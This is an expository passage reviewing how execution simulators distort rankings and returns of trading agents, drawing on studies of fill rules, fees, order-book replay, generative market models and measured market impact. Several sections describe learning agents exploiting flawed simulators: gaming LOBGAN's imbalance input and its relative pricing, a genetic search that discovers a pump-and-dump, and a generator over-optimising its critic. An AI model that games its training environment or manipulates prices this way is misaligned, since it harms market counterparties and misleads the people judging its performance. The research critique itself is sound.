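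Commission adds 1 basis point. The simulator cancels any part of an order above a set share of *V*, and all impact is temporary.

The near-ideal setting fills every order completely and immediately, with no spread, impact or volatility charge. The default setting delays orders by one step, caps them at 5% of volume, sets κ to 0.15 and adds the volatility charge. Suppose a policy buys 350 shares at a close of $100, in a step with a volume of one million shares and a price range of 1%. It pays $100.02 a share in the near-ideal setting and about $100.125 in the default setting, where impact adds half a basis point and the volatility charge adds 10 basis points.

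### How far two rankings agree

Xue ranked the policies by average Sharpe ratio and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau). To calculate it, take every pair of policies and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and zero on average for unrelated ones. Xue used τ_b, a version that adjusts for ties. The twelve policies form 66 pairs. In the volatile market, 40 pairs kept their order between the near-ideal and default settings and 26 switched, so τ was (40 − 26)/66, or 0.21. In the calm market, τ was 0.82, which corresponds to about six switches.

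Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile market and 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm one, which overlap slightly. The table shows how closely each setting agrees with the near-ideal ranking in the volatile market.

| Setting | Delay (steps) | Cap, share of volume | Spread (basis points) | κ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Tight cap | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
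| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 20 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Long delay | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

Across the same five settings, τ ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 in the calm market and from 0.30 to 0.58 in the market with jumps.

In the volatile market, classical rules took the top five places under near-ideal fills, and even the random allocator finished ahead of all five language models. Under the default setting, language-model policies took four of the top five places. Of the 26 pairs that switched order, 21 consisted of a classical rule and a language model. The intervals around the leading scores overlap heavily, so neither ranking reliably shows which group is better. A developer who relied on the rankings could have favored either group, depending on the fill rule.

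### What moved the ranking

Rankings by total return were more stable than rankings by Sharpe ratio. Between the near-ideal and default settings, τ for total return was 0.97 in the calm market, 0.70 in the volatile one and 0.61 in the one with jumps, compared with 0.82, 0.21 and 0.52 for the Sharpe ratio. Each run has only 12 returns, so one or two can dominate the measured variability, which is the denominator of the Sharpe ratio. For example, a policy might earn 0.5% on six steps and 1.5% on the other six. If a delay changes which price moves it catches, one gain of 1.5% might become 3.5% and one gain of 0.5% might become a loss of 1.5%. The total return would barely change, from 12.7% to 12.6%, but the Sharpe ratio would fall by more than half.

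Two policies were most likely to swap ranks when they traded different amounts. Xue divided the twelve policies into three groups of four by turnover. In the volatile market, 23 of the 26 swaps were between policies in different groups, and each group had one swap within it. But turnover depended partly on the execution setting, and it varied little, with 18 to 20 fills per run for classical rules and 15 to 18 for language models.

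At $100,000, the volume cap never limited a trade. A full position was about 350 shares, while the caps allowed roughly 50,000 in the default setting and 10,000 in the tight-cap setting. The tight-cap setting therefore repeated the default one, and 11 of the 12 policies produced identical records in both. The twelfth was a language model whose answers varied between runs, and that variation alone moved τ from 0.21 to 0.27. Market impact also stayed well below 1 basis point. The default setting thus differed from the near-ideal one mainly in the one-step delay and the volatility charge, so the τ of 0.21 reflects almost nothing of limited liquidity or market impact.

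Xue repeated the test for the seven classical rules with $30 million. A full position was now about 105,000 shares, the cap limited 33% to 95% of fills, and the impact charge could reach 75 basis points. The ranking was just as stable, with a τ of 0.81 at both account sizes. As with commission, a constraint that costs all the policies about the same amount does not necessarily change their ranking.

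For the same reason, harsher settings did not always reorder the policies more. The ranking under the harsh setting was closer to the near-ideal ranking than the default one was. Agreement fell steadily only when Xue worsened impact, cap and delay together. For the classical rules, it fell from 1.00 in a liquid market to 0.81 and then 0.43. A policy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking, so Xue recommends rerunning the whole ranking instead of correcting scores one at a time.

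The language models complicate the comparison because they could make new decisions once their holdings differed. The average Sharpe ratio fell for all seven classical rules and rose for all five language models when the setting changed from near-ideal to default. The return of deepseek-v4-pro rose from 5.0% to 7.6%. Friction can have this effect if it blocks or delays trades that would have lost money. To separate the effect of fills from that of decisions, Xue replayed the original decisions of a smaller set of nine policies under the default setting. This gave a τ of 0.56, compared with 0.44 when the policies made new decisions. Fills alone therefore changed the ranking, while the remaining difference could come from new holdings or from random variation in the models' answers.

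Even the buy-and-hold benchmark's return depended on whether it started with cash or shares. In the harsh setting, it appeared to lose more return to friction than any other policy, though it trades least. It started with cash, so the delay kept it out of the market at first. When Xue started it with shares instead, its return in that setting rose by 2.5 percentage points on average.

### Where the ranking held

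The low agreement came from a market with only two assets. With a fixed set of 11 policies, τ rose from 0.24 for two assets to 0.71 for three and for five, and to 0.85 for ten. The intervals are wide and overlap, so these results are weak evidence of a steady trend, but they are a good reason not to treat 0.21 as typical. Agreement did not rise consistently with longer tests. For the nine policies, τ was 0.44 after 12 decisions, 0.83 after 30, 0.39 after 60 and 0.89 after 120.

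Rankings changed most when the leading scores were close together. Whenever the Sharpe ratios of the first and fifth policies differed by less than 0.6, τ was 0.42 or lower. Xue also ran the seven classical rules on real prices of eight exchange-traded funds and bitcoin, from 2022 and 2025. In those tests, τ stayed between 0.71 and 0.90, and only the wide spread changed the top three.

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on real share prices with recorded quotes. Five models each managed $1 million of S&P 500 shares, with 44 daily rebalances from March to May 2026. The simulator filled purchases at the ask and sales at the bid, but did not model market impact. Adding the half-spreads back to the simulated return gives the frictionless return for the same trades, and subtracting them a second time from the simulated return gives an estimate of the return if spreads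 doubled.

| Model | Turnover (times portfolio) | No spread | Recorded spread | Doubled spread (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.7 | 22.9 | 14.8% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.8 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.6 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 41.4 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| gpt-5 | 21.6 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Charging the recorded spread changes the ranking only by swapping Qwen3-Max and gpt-4o-mini, so τ is 0.8. It also lowers both models' returns below an index fund's 5.8%. With doubled spreads, Qwen3-Max would fall from third place to last. These are single runs over one two-month period, so the order could easily differ in another period. The effect of the spread on each set of trades is more reliable because it follows directly from the recorded quotes.

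### Ideal and realistic fills in TradeArena

Xue's benchmark runs on TradeArena, a testbed for trading agents with a configurable execution simulator. In an earlier TradeArena experiment, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) compared ideal fills with a realistic setting that includes commission, slippage, delays, volume limits and rejected orders. The agent followed fixed rules based on momentum and news signals and used no language model.

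| Market | Agent, ideal fills | Agent, realistic fills | Buy and hold, realistic fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three artificial assets, 30 random paths | 45.8% | 40.6% | 26.9% |
| S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, 2021–2026 | 96.5% | 13.6% | 14.3% |

The agent beat buying and holding on the artificial paths under either setting, but on the historical prices, realistic fills removed most of its return and left it slightly behind. The 83-point gap between the ideal and realistic runs is surprisingly large for an agent that trades only once a week, but it comes from a single price history. The simulator also rejected 62 of the agent's orders in the realistic run and none in the ideal one, so the agent held different positions in the two runs. The gap therefore includes missed gains as well as trading costs.

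Xue did not report how buying and holding performed under ideal fills. That strategy had 68 rejected orders in the realistic run, so it would probably have done better with ideal fills too. The experiment shows that the agent's return depends heavily on the simulator, but it doesn't show whether ideal fills would have reversed the agent's ranking against buying and holding.

### Fees in prediction markets

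In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed order books from Kalshi, an exchange where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. They tested three agents on four events from January 2026 (a bitcoin price, a temperature in New York and two American football outcomes). Each agent had $1,000 per event and could act every five minutes. One agent was the language model gpt-4.1-nano, another traded at random, and the third followed Bollinger Bands, a rule that buys when the price falls well below its recent average and sells when it rises well above it.

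For an order that trades immediately, the fee per contract is 7% × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the price in dollars. An order that waits in the book pays a quarter of that. The fee for an immediate trade is highest at a price of 50 cents, where it is 1.75 cents per contract. Multiplying this maximum by the number of contracts gives an upper limit on each agent's fees.

| Agent | Contracts | Profit after fees | Profit per contract | Most it could have paid in fees |
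|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger Bands | 714 | $66.68 | 9.3 cents | $12.50 |
| Random | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents | $1.45 |
| Language model | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents | $36.35 |

Fees explain at most a third of the language model's loss, although Arora and Malpani present the results as an illustration of how transaction costs can hurt active traders. They did not run the agents without fees, but refunding all fees on the same trades would leave the three agents in the same order. The language model finished last because it traded 25 times as much as the random agent, even though it lost slightly less per contract. The success of Bollinger Bands is also fragile, since $64.10 of its profit came from the bitcoin event.

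*AlphaOpsBench* (2026) isolates the effect of fees in tests on Polymarket. A language model wrote trading programs from short descriptions of strategies, and the researchers applied different fees to 153,907 finished replays without changing any trades. The mean return fell from 0.63% without fees to 0.22% with a 1% fee and −0.20% with a 2% fee. The median return was negative with a 1% fee, and about 9% of the replays that had been profitable no longer were.

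The researchers also ran 529 replays in which fees and other frictions could affect later trades, to find out when subtracting fees afterwards gives the right answer. With $1,000 of starting capital, it gave practically the same result as charging fees during the run. With $20, the result could be very wrong. One program would have lost 20 cents with fees subtracted afterwards, but it lost $8.99 when it paid them as it traded, because they changed what it could afford to buy. Another lost less than expected because it could no longer afford some losing trades. Xu and colleagues likewise advise rerunning a policy whenever delays or limited capital would change its later trades.

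The programs in *AlphaOpsBench* ran in two simulators. In one, which assumes that liquidity is available around recorded trades, 322 of 323 tasks earned a positive average return. In the other, which replays the order book with delays and partial fills, none of 380 did. The gap between these results doesn't measure the effect of the fill rule, because the sets of programs differed and the standard runs lasted up to 48 hours in one simulator and two hours in the other.

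### Assumptions hidden in the data and the software

Even with a recorded order book, a simulator may have to assume when an agent's order fills. Many records give the total number of shares waiting at each price but not the individual orders. If someone cancels 100 of those shares, an agent waiting in the queue moves forward only if the cancelled shares were ahead of it, which the totals don't show.

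*Same Book, Different Fills* (Danait, Zamora and Boier, 2026) measured how assumptions about cancelled orders affect trading costs, using 1,080 five-minute periods for each of two shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It kept the recorded prices, quantities and trades the same and assumed that cancellations came from the front of the queue, from the back or at random. For the less actively traded share, a policy that waited with limit orders cost 8.0 basis points under the front rule and 9.0 under the back rule. A policy that traded immediately cost 10.0 under both, because its fills did not depend on the queue.

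On average, waiting was cheapest for both shares under every rule, followed by a mixture of waiting and trading immediately. But the best policy in an individual period differed between rules in 0.8% to 14.3% of cases, depending on the share and the pair of rules compared. All three rules reproduce the same recorded order book, so checking a simulator against that record would not show which rule is right.

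Software can also change the result when the developer's assumptions stay the same. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 strategies in five backtesting programs with identical data and stated costs. The programs gave identical results when trading was free. With costs, total returns differed by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 of the strategies, but by up to 3.71 points for strategies with high turnover. The differences never changed a Sharpe ratio from positive to negative. In a separate check, the paper found that Backtrader, a popular library, by default divides the commission rate the user enters by 100. A developer who entered 10 basis points would unknowingly test with 0.1 basis points.

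Simulated costs can also be unrealistically high. Xue describes the six settings as stress tests, not estimates of costs in any particular market. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) tested a language-model portfolio manager over a year of rebalancing every two weeks. Under the low-cost setting, it had a Sharpe ratio of 2.26. Under the high-cost setting, it lost about 75% of its money, although it replaced only about 14% of its portfolio each time. The simulator charged 5.3% of the portfolio per rebalance, which over 26 rebalances is enough to cause that loss by itself. Qu and Chen concluded that they had miscalibrated the setting.

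## Simulated markets that respond to the agent

Most of the simulators in the last two sections took prices as given and added no more than a charge for market impact. But when an agent places large orders, other traders see them and respond. Some simulators include this response, and agents have found ways to profit from errors in how it is simulated.

### Why a replay cannot show impact

To measure an order's impact, a developer has to compare two prices:

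impact = expected mid-price with the order − expected mid-price without it

Historical data can contain prices with the agent's trades or without them, but not both. A market replay takes the prices without the agent from the record and uses only the exchange's matching rules to calculate the effect of the agent's orders.

Suppose an agent buys the 800 shares of the earlier example, which raises the best ask from $585.94 to $586.89. In the recording, a seller then offered 200 shares at $585.95. The replay adds this offer to the book, which brings the best ask back to within a cent of its original price. A seller who had seen an ask of $586.89 would probably have asked for a higher price, but in the replay the agent can buy again at almost the old price each time a recorded offer arrives.

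Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, using an agent that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of the volume traded. The replayed mid-price rose further than in a reactive simulator, where new sell orders refilled the book, but it returned to its recorded path soon after the buying ended. A replay can therefore exaggerate the immediate cost of fast trading while leaving out the lasting cost. A large limit order hardly moved the replayed price, because the recorded traders could not react to it.

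*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that backtesting agents that trade through limit orders requires artificial rules for when those orders fill. Replay is still used for training, however. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) matches its agents' quotes against historical orders. Its simulation charges no fees, although the real venue does, and the paper acknowledges that the recorded traders never reprice or withdraw in response to the agents.

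### Where a response comes from

In an agent-based simulator, the market's response to the agent comes from the rules the artificial traders follow. In *Get Real*, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019) simulated two populations of traders in ABIDES. One consisted only of "zero intelligence" traders, who ignore the order book and act on a noisy estimate of what the share is worth. The other added market makers, momentum traders and traders who learn from past orders. If an agent's purchases raise the price, traders with a fixed idea of the share's value become more willing to sell, while momentum traders buy. The net effect depends on how many of each there are. The developer has to choose those numbers with little evidence, since public market data do not identify who placed each order.

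A generative simulator has no separate traders. LOBGAN, the model that Coletta and colleagues studied, is a neural network that receives a summary of the recent market plus some random numbers and produces the next order. During training, a second network tries to tell its orders from recorded ones, and LOBGAN learns to fool it. The agent under test can influence LOBGAN only by changing the summary, which covers the spread, the volume in the book, recent price changes and the balance between buying and selling in recent trades. It also includes the order book imbalance:

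imbalance = shares wanted at the best bid / (shares wanted at the best bid + shares offered at the best ask)

In the example book, the imbalance is 18/218, or 0.08. An agent that posts a limit order for 200 shares at the best bid raises the imbalance to 0.52 without trading.

### Looking realistic and reacting realistically

Coletta and colleagues distinguish realism in isolation from interactive realism. A simulator has the first if its output resembles real data when nobody interferes, and the second if it responds to an outside trader as a real market would. Vyetrenko and colleagues compiled a long list of tests for realism in isolation. In real markets, for example, returns have almost no autocorrelation beyond about 20 minutes, large price moves are more common than a normal distribution allows, and volatile periods cluster together. On these tests, the simulated population with more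 kinds of trader came closer to real markets than the zero-intelligence population, though clear discrepancies remained.

A market replay passes every test of this kind because its output is real data. It even passes a test that seems to measure the market's response to orders, by checking how far prices move when buying outweighs selling. The recorded prices show the right relationship, but they would not respond to a new order.

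To test interactive realism, researchers run the same simulation with and without an order. LOBGAN did well when the test order consisted of market orders. The price increase followed a concave curve and then settled at roughly two-thirds of its peak, as empirical studies have found. But large limit orders unexpectedly moved the price more than market orders did. The researchers traced this partly to the imbalance at the best quotes. When they held that input at a constant high value and let all the others run normally, the price drifted up, and when they held it at a constant low value, the price drifted down. Imbalance helps predict real prices, but LOBGAN relied on it too heavily.

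### How simple strategies beat LOBGAN

Coletta and colleagues then wrote trading strategies to exploit the model. Each one is a round trip, so any profit is cash.

The simplest strategy was a naive market maker. It posted equal buy and sell orders at a fixed distance from the best quotes, and every five seconds it replaced any that were no longer at that distance. It made consistent profits at a range of distances. It lost money only when it quoted exactly at the best prices, because its orders filled so often that it built up large holdings, which were expensive to unwind. Real market makers also earn money, but they have to adjust their quotes to their holdings and protect themselves from better-informed traders, so a strategy that does neither should not profit so reliably.

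Another strategy shifted the imbalance by keeping a buy order for 200 shares one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid and a sell order for 20 shares one tick above the best ask. LOBGAN responded to the heavy buying interest by moving the price up. The strategy accumulated shares as the price rose, then sold them all with a market order after ten minutes. The sale cost less than the price rise had earned. Buying with market orders also pushed the price up, but the cost of selling the shares afterwards made it unprofitable.

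The last hand-written strategy exploited the way LOBGAN prices its orders. The network sets each price as a distance from the best quote on the same side, not as a dollar amount. Suppose the best ask is $101 and the agent posts a small sell order at $99. A new sell order that LOBGAN places $1 above the best ask is now priced at $100 instead of $102. The agent's small order has lowered the price of every sell order that follows, though real sellers would have no reason to accept the lower price. The agent also keeps a larger sell order of 300 shares in the book, builds up a short position and profits as the price falls further.

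Finally, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent that observed only its own holdings and the spread, and chose among 15 ways of placing its quotes. When the spread was wide, it acted much like the naive market maker. When it held many shares, it posted a large buy order near the best bid and a sell order further from the ask, which supported the price of its holdings. When it was short, it posted only a large sell order. The agent found this mixture of the market-making and imbalance strategies without being instructed to attack the model, though the researchers had made it easier to find by adding one-sided quotes to a standard list of actions.

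Coletta and colleagues stress that these strategies attack a neural network and are not illegal market manipulation, because every order had a reasonable chance of filling and the strategies never cancelled an order just to avoid a trade.

### The repairs and their limits

The researchers retrained LOBGAN with three different sets of inputs and ran the market maker and the imbalance strategy again.

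| Version | Inputs | Imbalance strategy | Market maker | Realism in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As above | Profit | Profit | Good |
| v1 | More measures of imbalance, volume and returns | About break-even | Loss | Similar, with slightly better prices |
| v2 | v1 without the imbalance at the best quotes | No longer controls the price | Slight loss, highly variable | Worse; prices strayed over 20% from the open |
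| v3 | Imbalance over a random number of levels, from one to five | Substantial loss | Substantial loss | Better than v2; prices strayed about 10% |

Removing the imbalance altogether protected the model but made its prices less realistic, because the model had lost a real predictor of price changes. Adding inputs removed most of the problem without making prices less realistic. In the two versions that best stopped the imbalance strategy, prices trended too strongly when no agent was trading.

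Coletta and colleagues tested these repairs only against two strategies they already knew. They do not report training a new reinforcement learning agent against any repaired version, and such an agent might have found another weakness. None of the versions changed how LOBGAN prices its orders, so the pricing attack remained possible. The researchers left that problem for future work, along with a proposal to include profit-seeking agents while training the generator. The substantial losses under v3 do not prove that its response is right, but the researchers prefer a simulator that is too hard to one that is too easy.

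### Later generators

Newer generators are much larger, and some developers have considered how their models respond to orders. *TradeFM* (2026) injected orders at ten times the normal frequency, described the price response as realistic, and proposed using the model to train agents. *DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) lets the user set future conditions such as trend, volatility and liquidity, then generates a matching order book. This can show what a falling market would look like, but a developer who wants to know how an agent's purchase would affect the market would have to specify that effect as an input.

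*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) further trains a finished generator against a critic, a network that scores how real the generator's output looks. The paper reports that the generator eventually over-optimises this score, with a measurable "hacking window". The generator exploits the critic much as a trading agent exploits a flawed simulator.

The most thorough test of how such models react is *LOB-Impact Benchmark* by Nigmatulin and colleagues, who inserted large orders into five generators on five US stocks. Each order was split into 100 pieces and made up 10% of market orders while it ran. To separate the model's reaction from the mechanical effect of using up the book, they ran every test twice from the same starting point, once normally and once "blind". In the blind run, the simulated exchange filled the orders, but the network received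 no sign of them. The price moved at least three times as far in the normal run as in the blind one for all 25 combinations of model and stock, so most of the impact came from the networks' reactions. The networks had learned these reactions solely from training to predict the next order message.

But the size and shape of the reaction were wrong. The models' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with 0.5 for the square-root law. For AMD shares, the impact was 4 to 17 times as strong as in real markets, and it was even stronger for Electronic Arts, which was not in the training data. In real markets, about a third of the impact disappears within one or two times the duration of the order. In four of the five models, AMD's price kept moving in the order's direction after the order had ended. In the fifth, the price partly fell back, but it drifted so much on its own that the fall can't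 be taken as evidence of the impact fading.

An agent trained in such a market would probably trade too little, since large orders cost far more than they should. It would also have no reason to pause between orders, because the price never recovers. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that these simulators "can reward schedules that a real book would punish". The tests used buy orders and sell orders separately, so they do not show whether an agent could make money from a round trip.

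Simulators that imitated recorded data more closely did not reliably respond to orders more realistically. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked the simulators by how closely their output matched real order flow and by how close their impact exponent was to 0.5. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 for Google's shares and −0.71 for Microsoft's. The researchers tentatively blame the models' short memory, which does not reach back to the price before the order began. Two models with longer memories failed in the same way, but even their memories covered only a fraction of a large order.

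### False profits that impact removes and creates

Simulating market impact removes the false profit that comes from unlimited size. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* tested this with an agent that had a genuine forecast of the price. The simulator keeps a running total of recent buying minus selling. When buying has dominated, other traders become more likely to sell, so a large purchase raises the price less and less, and part of the rise later fades. The agent's profit increased steadily with its position limit when this feedback was absent, but levelled off or fell beyond a certain size when it was included.

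An agent may also be able to profit from the feedback in a different way. Each trade enters the running total as the square root of its size, so 100 purchases of one share count ten times as much as one purchase of 100 shares. Suppose an agent makes many small purchases, then uses a few large trades to sell more shares than it bought. It is now short, while the total still makes sales by others more likely. The total fades at a rate chosen to agree with a no-arbitrage condition, but small and large trades still count differently. The strategy would have to be tested to see whether it earns enough to cover the spread.

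In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) ran the same search with and without market impact. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable list of 800 actions by copying the best candidates, recombining them and making random changes. Each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The market contained 900 artificial traders, who combined an estimate of the share's value with a tendency to follow recent price moves. The search covered 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, which required 15 million runs of the market.

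Without market impact, the best list mostly bought shares. The simulator credited any shares left at the end at a fixed value of 10,000 each. The market price was below that and buying never raised it, so each purchase made a nearly risk-free profit. With impact, the best list bought heavily at the start and drove the price up. The trend-following traders then kept pushing it up on their own, and the agent sold to them at higher prices. This is a pump-and-dump scheme, although none of the allowed actions referred to one.

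Adding market impact had removed one false profit but created an opportunity for another. The second profit is false to the extent that real traders would chase the price less eagerly than the artificial ones. Mizuta drew the weight each artificial trader gave to past returns from a range 100 times as wide as the range for the weight on the share's value, which favors the scheme. On its own, the simulated market still passed two standard tests of realism, for large price moves and for clusters of volatility. Every run used the same random numbers, so the winning list was fitted to one sequence of events. Mizuta also ran the whole search only once, so the result shows that such a search can find manipulation, but not how often it will.

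### A learned round trip

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave an agent a market that breaks the condition of linear permanent impact. If the agent buys *v* units (negative for a sale), then

price paid = old price + 0.0003 × *v*

new price = old price ± 0.0001 × |*v*|^0.1 + noise

with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales. The exponent of 0.1 is extreme. Buying 15 units, the most the agent could trade in one step, moves the price only 31% further than buying one.

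Each episode had 21 steps, and the last trade had to bring the agent's holdings back to zero. The agent was trained with DDPG for 500 episodes and observed its holdings, the time and the price. It learned to buy in each of the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

A rough calculation shows why this is profitable. Prices here are in multiples of 0.0001, and the agent buys 0.05 units of the asset at each step. Each purchase raises the price by 0.74, so 20 purchases raise it by 14.8. The agent pays an average of 7.2 above the starting price, including the temporary cost. It then sells the whole unit at once. Because the sale lowers the price only afterwards, the agent receives 14.8 minus a temporary cost of 3, or 11.8 above the starting price, and makes a profit of 4.6.

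Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the trained agent in 1,000 new runs at each of three levels of volatility. The table gives cash results in the same units of 0.0001.

| Volatility per step | Agent's average profit | Standard deviation | p-value | Average with the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (low) | 5 | 51 | 0.001 | 23 |
| 30 (medium) | 5 | 77 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 168 (high) | 11 | 434 | 0.40 | 48 |

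The profit is statistically significant at low and medium volatility but not at high volatility, though the agent may still have learned there. The standard deviation of its results is about 2.6 times the volatility in every row, which suggests that it held nearly the same positions each time. Its expected profit would then also be the same, but the results at high volatility are so noisy that it would take about 30,000 runs for an average of 5 to be two standard errors above zero.

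The last column comes from a numerical optimiser that knew the market's formula and its coefficients. When the optimiser had to estimate the coefficients from 500 simulated orders, it lost money at all three volatility levels. With 5,000 orders, it earned 13 at low volatility, more than the agent, but only 1 at medium volatility. The agent therefore needed less data to find some profit, though it found only about a fifth of the profit available.

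The reward printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the cash from each trade. Before the temporary cost is subtracted, a trade changes the agent's cash by −*v* × price, since buying costs money, but the printed reward is +*v* × price. This rewards the agent for buying and penalizes it for selling. An agent that bought one unit at 100 and sold it at 101 would gain 1 in cash but receive a total reward of −1.

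The formula may be a misprint, but Tsaknaki and colleagues use it to explain the agent's behaviour, since buying gives the highest immediate reward at each step. In an appendix, they reverse the sign, which makes the reward match the cash flow. The agent then sells first and buys at the end, with trades of about the same size.

The test profits are in cash, so the learned round trip makes money in this market. But selling slowly and buying back all at once earns as much on average as buying slowly and selling all at once, and the rules force the agent to close its position in the last step. By the paper's formula for expected cash, any policy that steadily buys or sells up to about 0.14 units a step will make a profit on average, whatever the agent's reason for choosing that direction. The agent did have to learn to keep its trades small, but the results do not establish that it bought because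 manipulation was profitable. The version with the matching sign would be a better test, but the paper describes only its behaviour in training and gives no test profits.

### Agents trained in reactive markets

Some developers use a reactive simulator to make an agent more robust. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (2026), Zhang and Yu built a market from ten neural networks. Each was trained on a different period of past prices to imitate an expert who knew future prices. Another network combined their actions and the agent's own orders into a price change. The simulator had no order book and charged a 0.5% fee.

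Zhang and Yu then tested the agent on 12 segments of historical prices for QQQ, a fund that tracks the NASDAQ 100 index. It returned 1.98% on average, compared with 0.96% for buying and holding, and its largest loss from a peak averaged 5.0%, compared with 9.1%. A reinforcement learning agent trained only on historical data did almost exactly as well as buying and holding.

| Market | Trained in the reactive simulator | Buy and hold |
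|---|---|---|
| Rising | 12.2% | 18.6% |
| Falling | −6.6% | −14.2% |
| Sideways or volatile | 0.3% | −1.6% |

An agent that kept a third to a half of its money in cash would show much the same pattern in rising and falling markets. The higher average return suggests some skill in timing, but it is based on only 12 segments. The test prices could not respond to the agent, so the results don't show whether it had learned the right response to impact. Zhang and Yu fitted the simulated price to historical prices but do not report checking how far it moves when the agent trades. The advantage over the agent trained on historical data could come from the simulated impact or from practice on different price paths. Zhang and Yu leave even trading with simulated money at live prices to future work.

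In *Right Place, Right Time*, Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to sell 5,000 units of Hang Seng index futures over a day in Simudyne's agent-based market simulator. The agent chose when to send 1,000 small orders. It trained on a simulation of 11 September 2023 and was tested on a simulation of the following day. Because the simulator can repeat a day with the same random numbers but without the agent, the researchers could split slippage into impact and "risk", the price movement that would have happened anyway. The table compares two standard schedules with the best learned schedule for each of two rewards, with gains shown as negative numbers.

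| Schedule | Risk | Impact | Total slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pace | −8.5 | 42.6 | 34.1 |
| In proportion to market volume | −5.3 | 40.9 | 35.6 |
| Learned, rewarded for low slippage | −28.8 | 48.5 | 19.8 |
| Learned, rewarded for low impact | −6.8 | 31.4 | 24.6 |

The schedule with the lowest slippage had more impact than either standard schedule. On the single test day, which was simulated ten times, its whole advantage came from selling when the price was favourable anyway. Olby and colleagues suggest that the agent took the shortcut of reducing risk because that was easier than reducing impact. The agent rewarded for low impact cut impact by about a quarter, mainly by selling in the busy period after lunch. That is a sensible way to trade, but the size of the reduction depends on the simulator's impact rule, and the agent has not traded outside the simulator.

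The simulator's rule relates the price change in each second to the net demand in that second, raised to a power of about 0.7. Olby and colleagues fitted it to recorded order flow, which shows how prices and demand moved together but not what one trader's order caused. Their agent could only sell, so it could not make a round trip. Under a rule of this shape, an agent that could also buy might profit by buying slowly and selling all at once, unless the artificial traders pulled the price back quickly enough. Olby and colleagues did not test for this.

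## Trading costs measured in real markets

To measure what a real order cost, researchers need to know which recorded trades belonged to it. Brokers, fund managers and exchanges have this information but rarely share it. With it, researchers can calculate the order's cost as its average slippage from the mid-price just before it started.

### A broker's orders

Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, started with 682,562 orders for US shares that Citigroup executed between December 2001 and June 2003. They narrowed these to 29,509, mainly by excluding companies outside the S&P 500, orders below 0.25% of a day's volume, and orders that clients had tied to the opening, closing or average price of the day. The median remaining order was 0.62% of a day's volume.

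For each order, they also recorded the mid-price half an hour after the last trade, since their estimates stopped changing at about that delay. The lasting price change and the cost per share came out as

permanent change = 0.314 × σ × (*Q*/*V*) × (*S*/*V*)^0.25

cost = half the permanent change + 0.142 × σ × (*Q*/(*V* × *T*))^0.6

where *Q* is the order's size, *V* the average daily volume, σ the daily volatility and *S* the number of shares the company has outstanding. *T* is the order's duration, measured as the fraction of a normal day's volume that trades in that time. The trader pays only half of the permanent change on average because it builds up while the order executes.

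The best-fitting exponent for permanent impact was 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10. Almgren and colleagues set it to 1, which is consistent with the data and meets Huberman and Stanzl's condition for ruling out price manipulation. For temporary impact, the exponent was 0.600 with a standard error of 0.038, so they rejected a square-root relationship, which would have an exponent of 0.5. The table shows the estimated cost, in basis points, of buying 10% of a day's volume.

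| Duration (*T*) | IBM | Darden Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 32 | 43 |
| 0.2 days | 25 | 32 |
| 0.5 days | 18 | 23 |

The costs of individual orders varied widely. The average was 4 basis points, but the middle half of orders ranged from a gain of 11 basis points to a cost of 19, and the formulas typically explained less than 1% of the variation. With this much variation, a developer would need at least 500 live orders to measure an average cost with a standard error of 1 basis point.

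### Every account on the Tokyo exchange

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a trader's successive market orders in the same direction on the same day as one metaorder, and used only those that lasted more than a minute. This rule can merge two unrelated decisions, or split one order if the trader briefly traded the other way. They then estimated the exponent δ in

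price change / daily volatility = *c* × (*Q*/*V*)^δ

for each stock and for each active trader. To see how much scatter to expect from limited data, they also simulated price changes with an exponent of exactly 0.5.

| | Number | Average exponent | Standard deviation | Standard deviation in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 2,299 | 0.489 | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| Traders | 1,293 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.167 |

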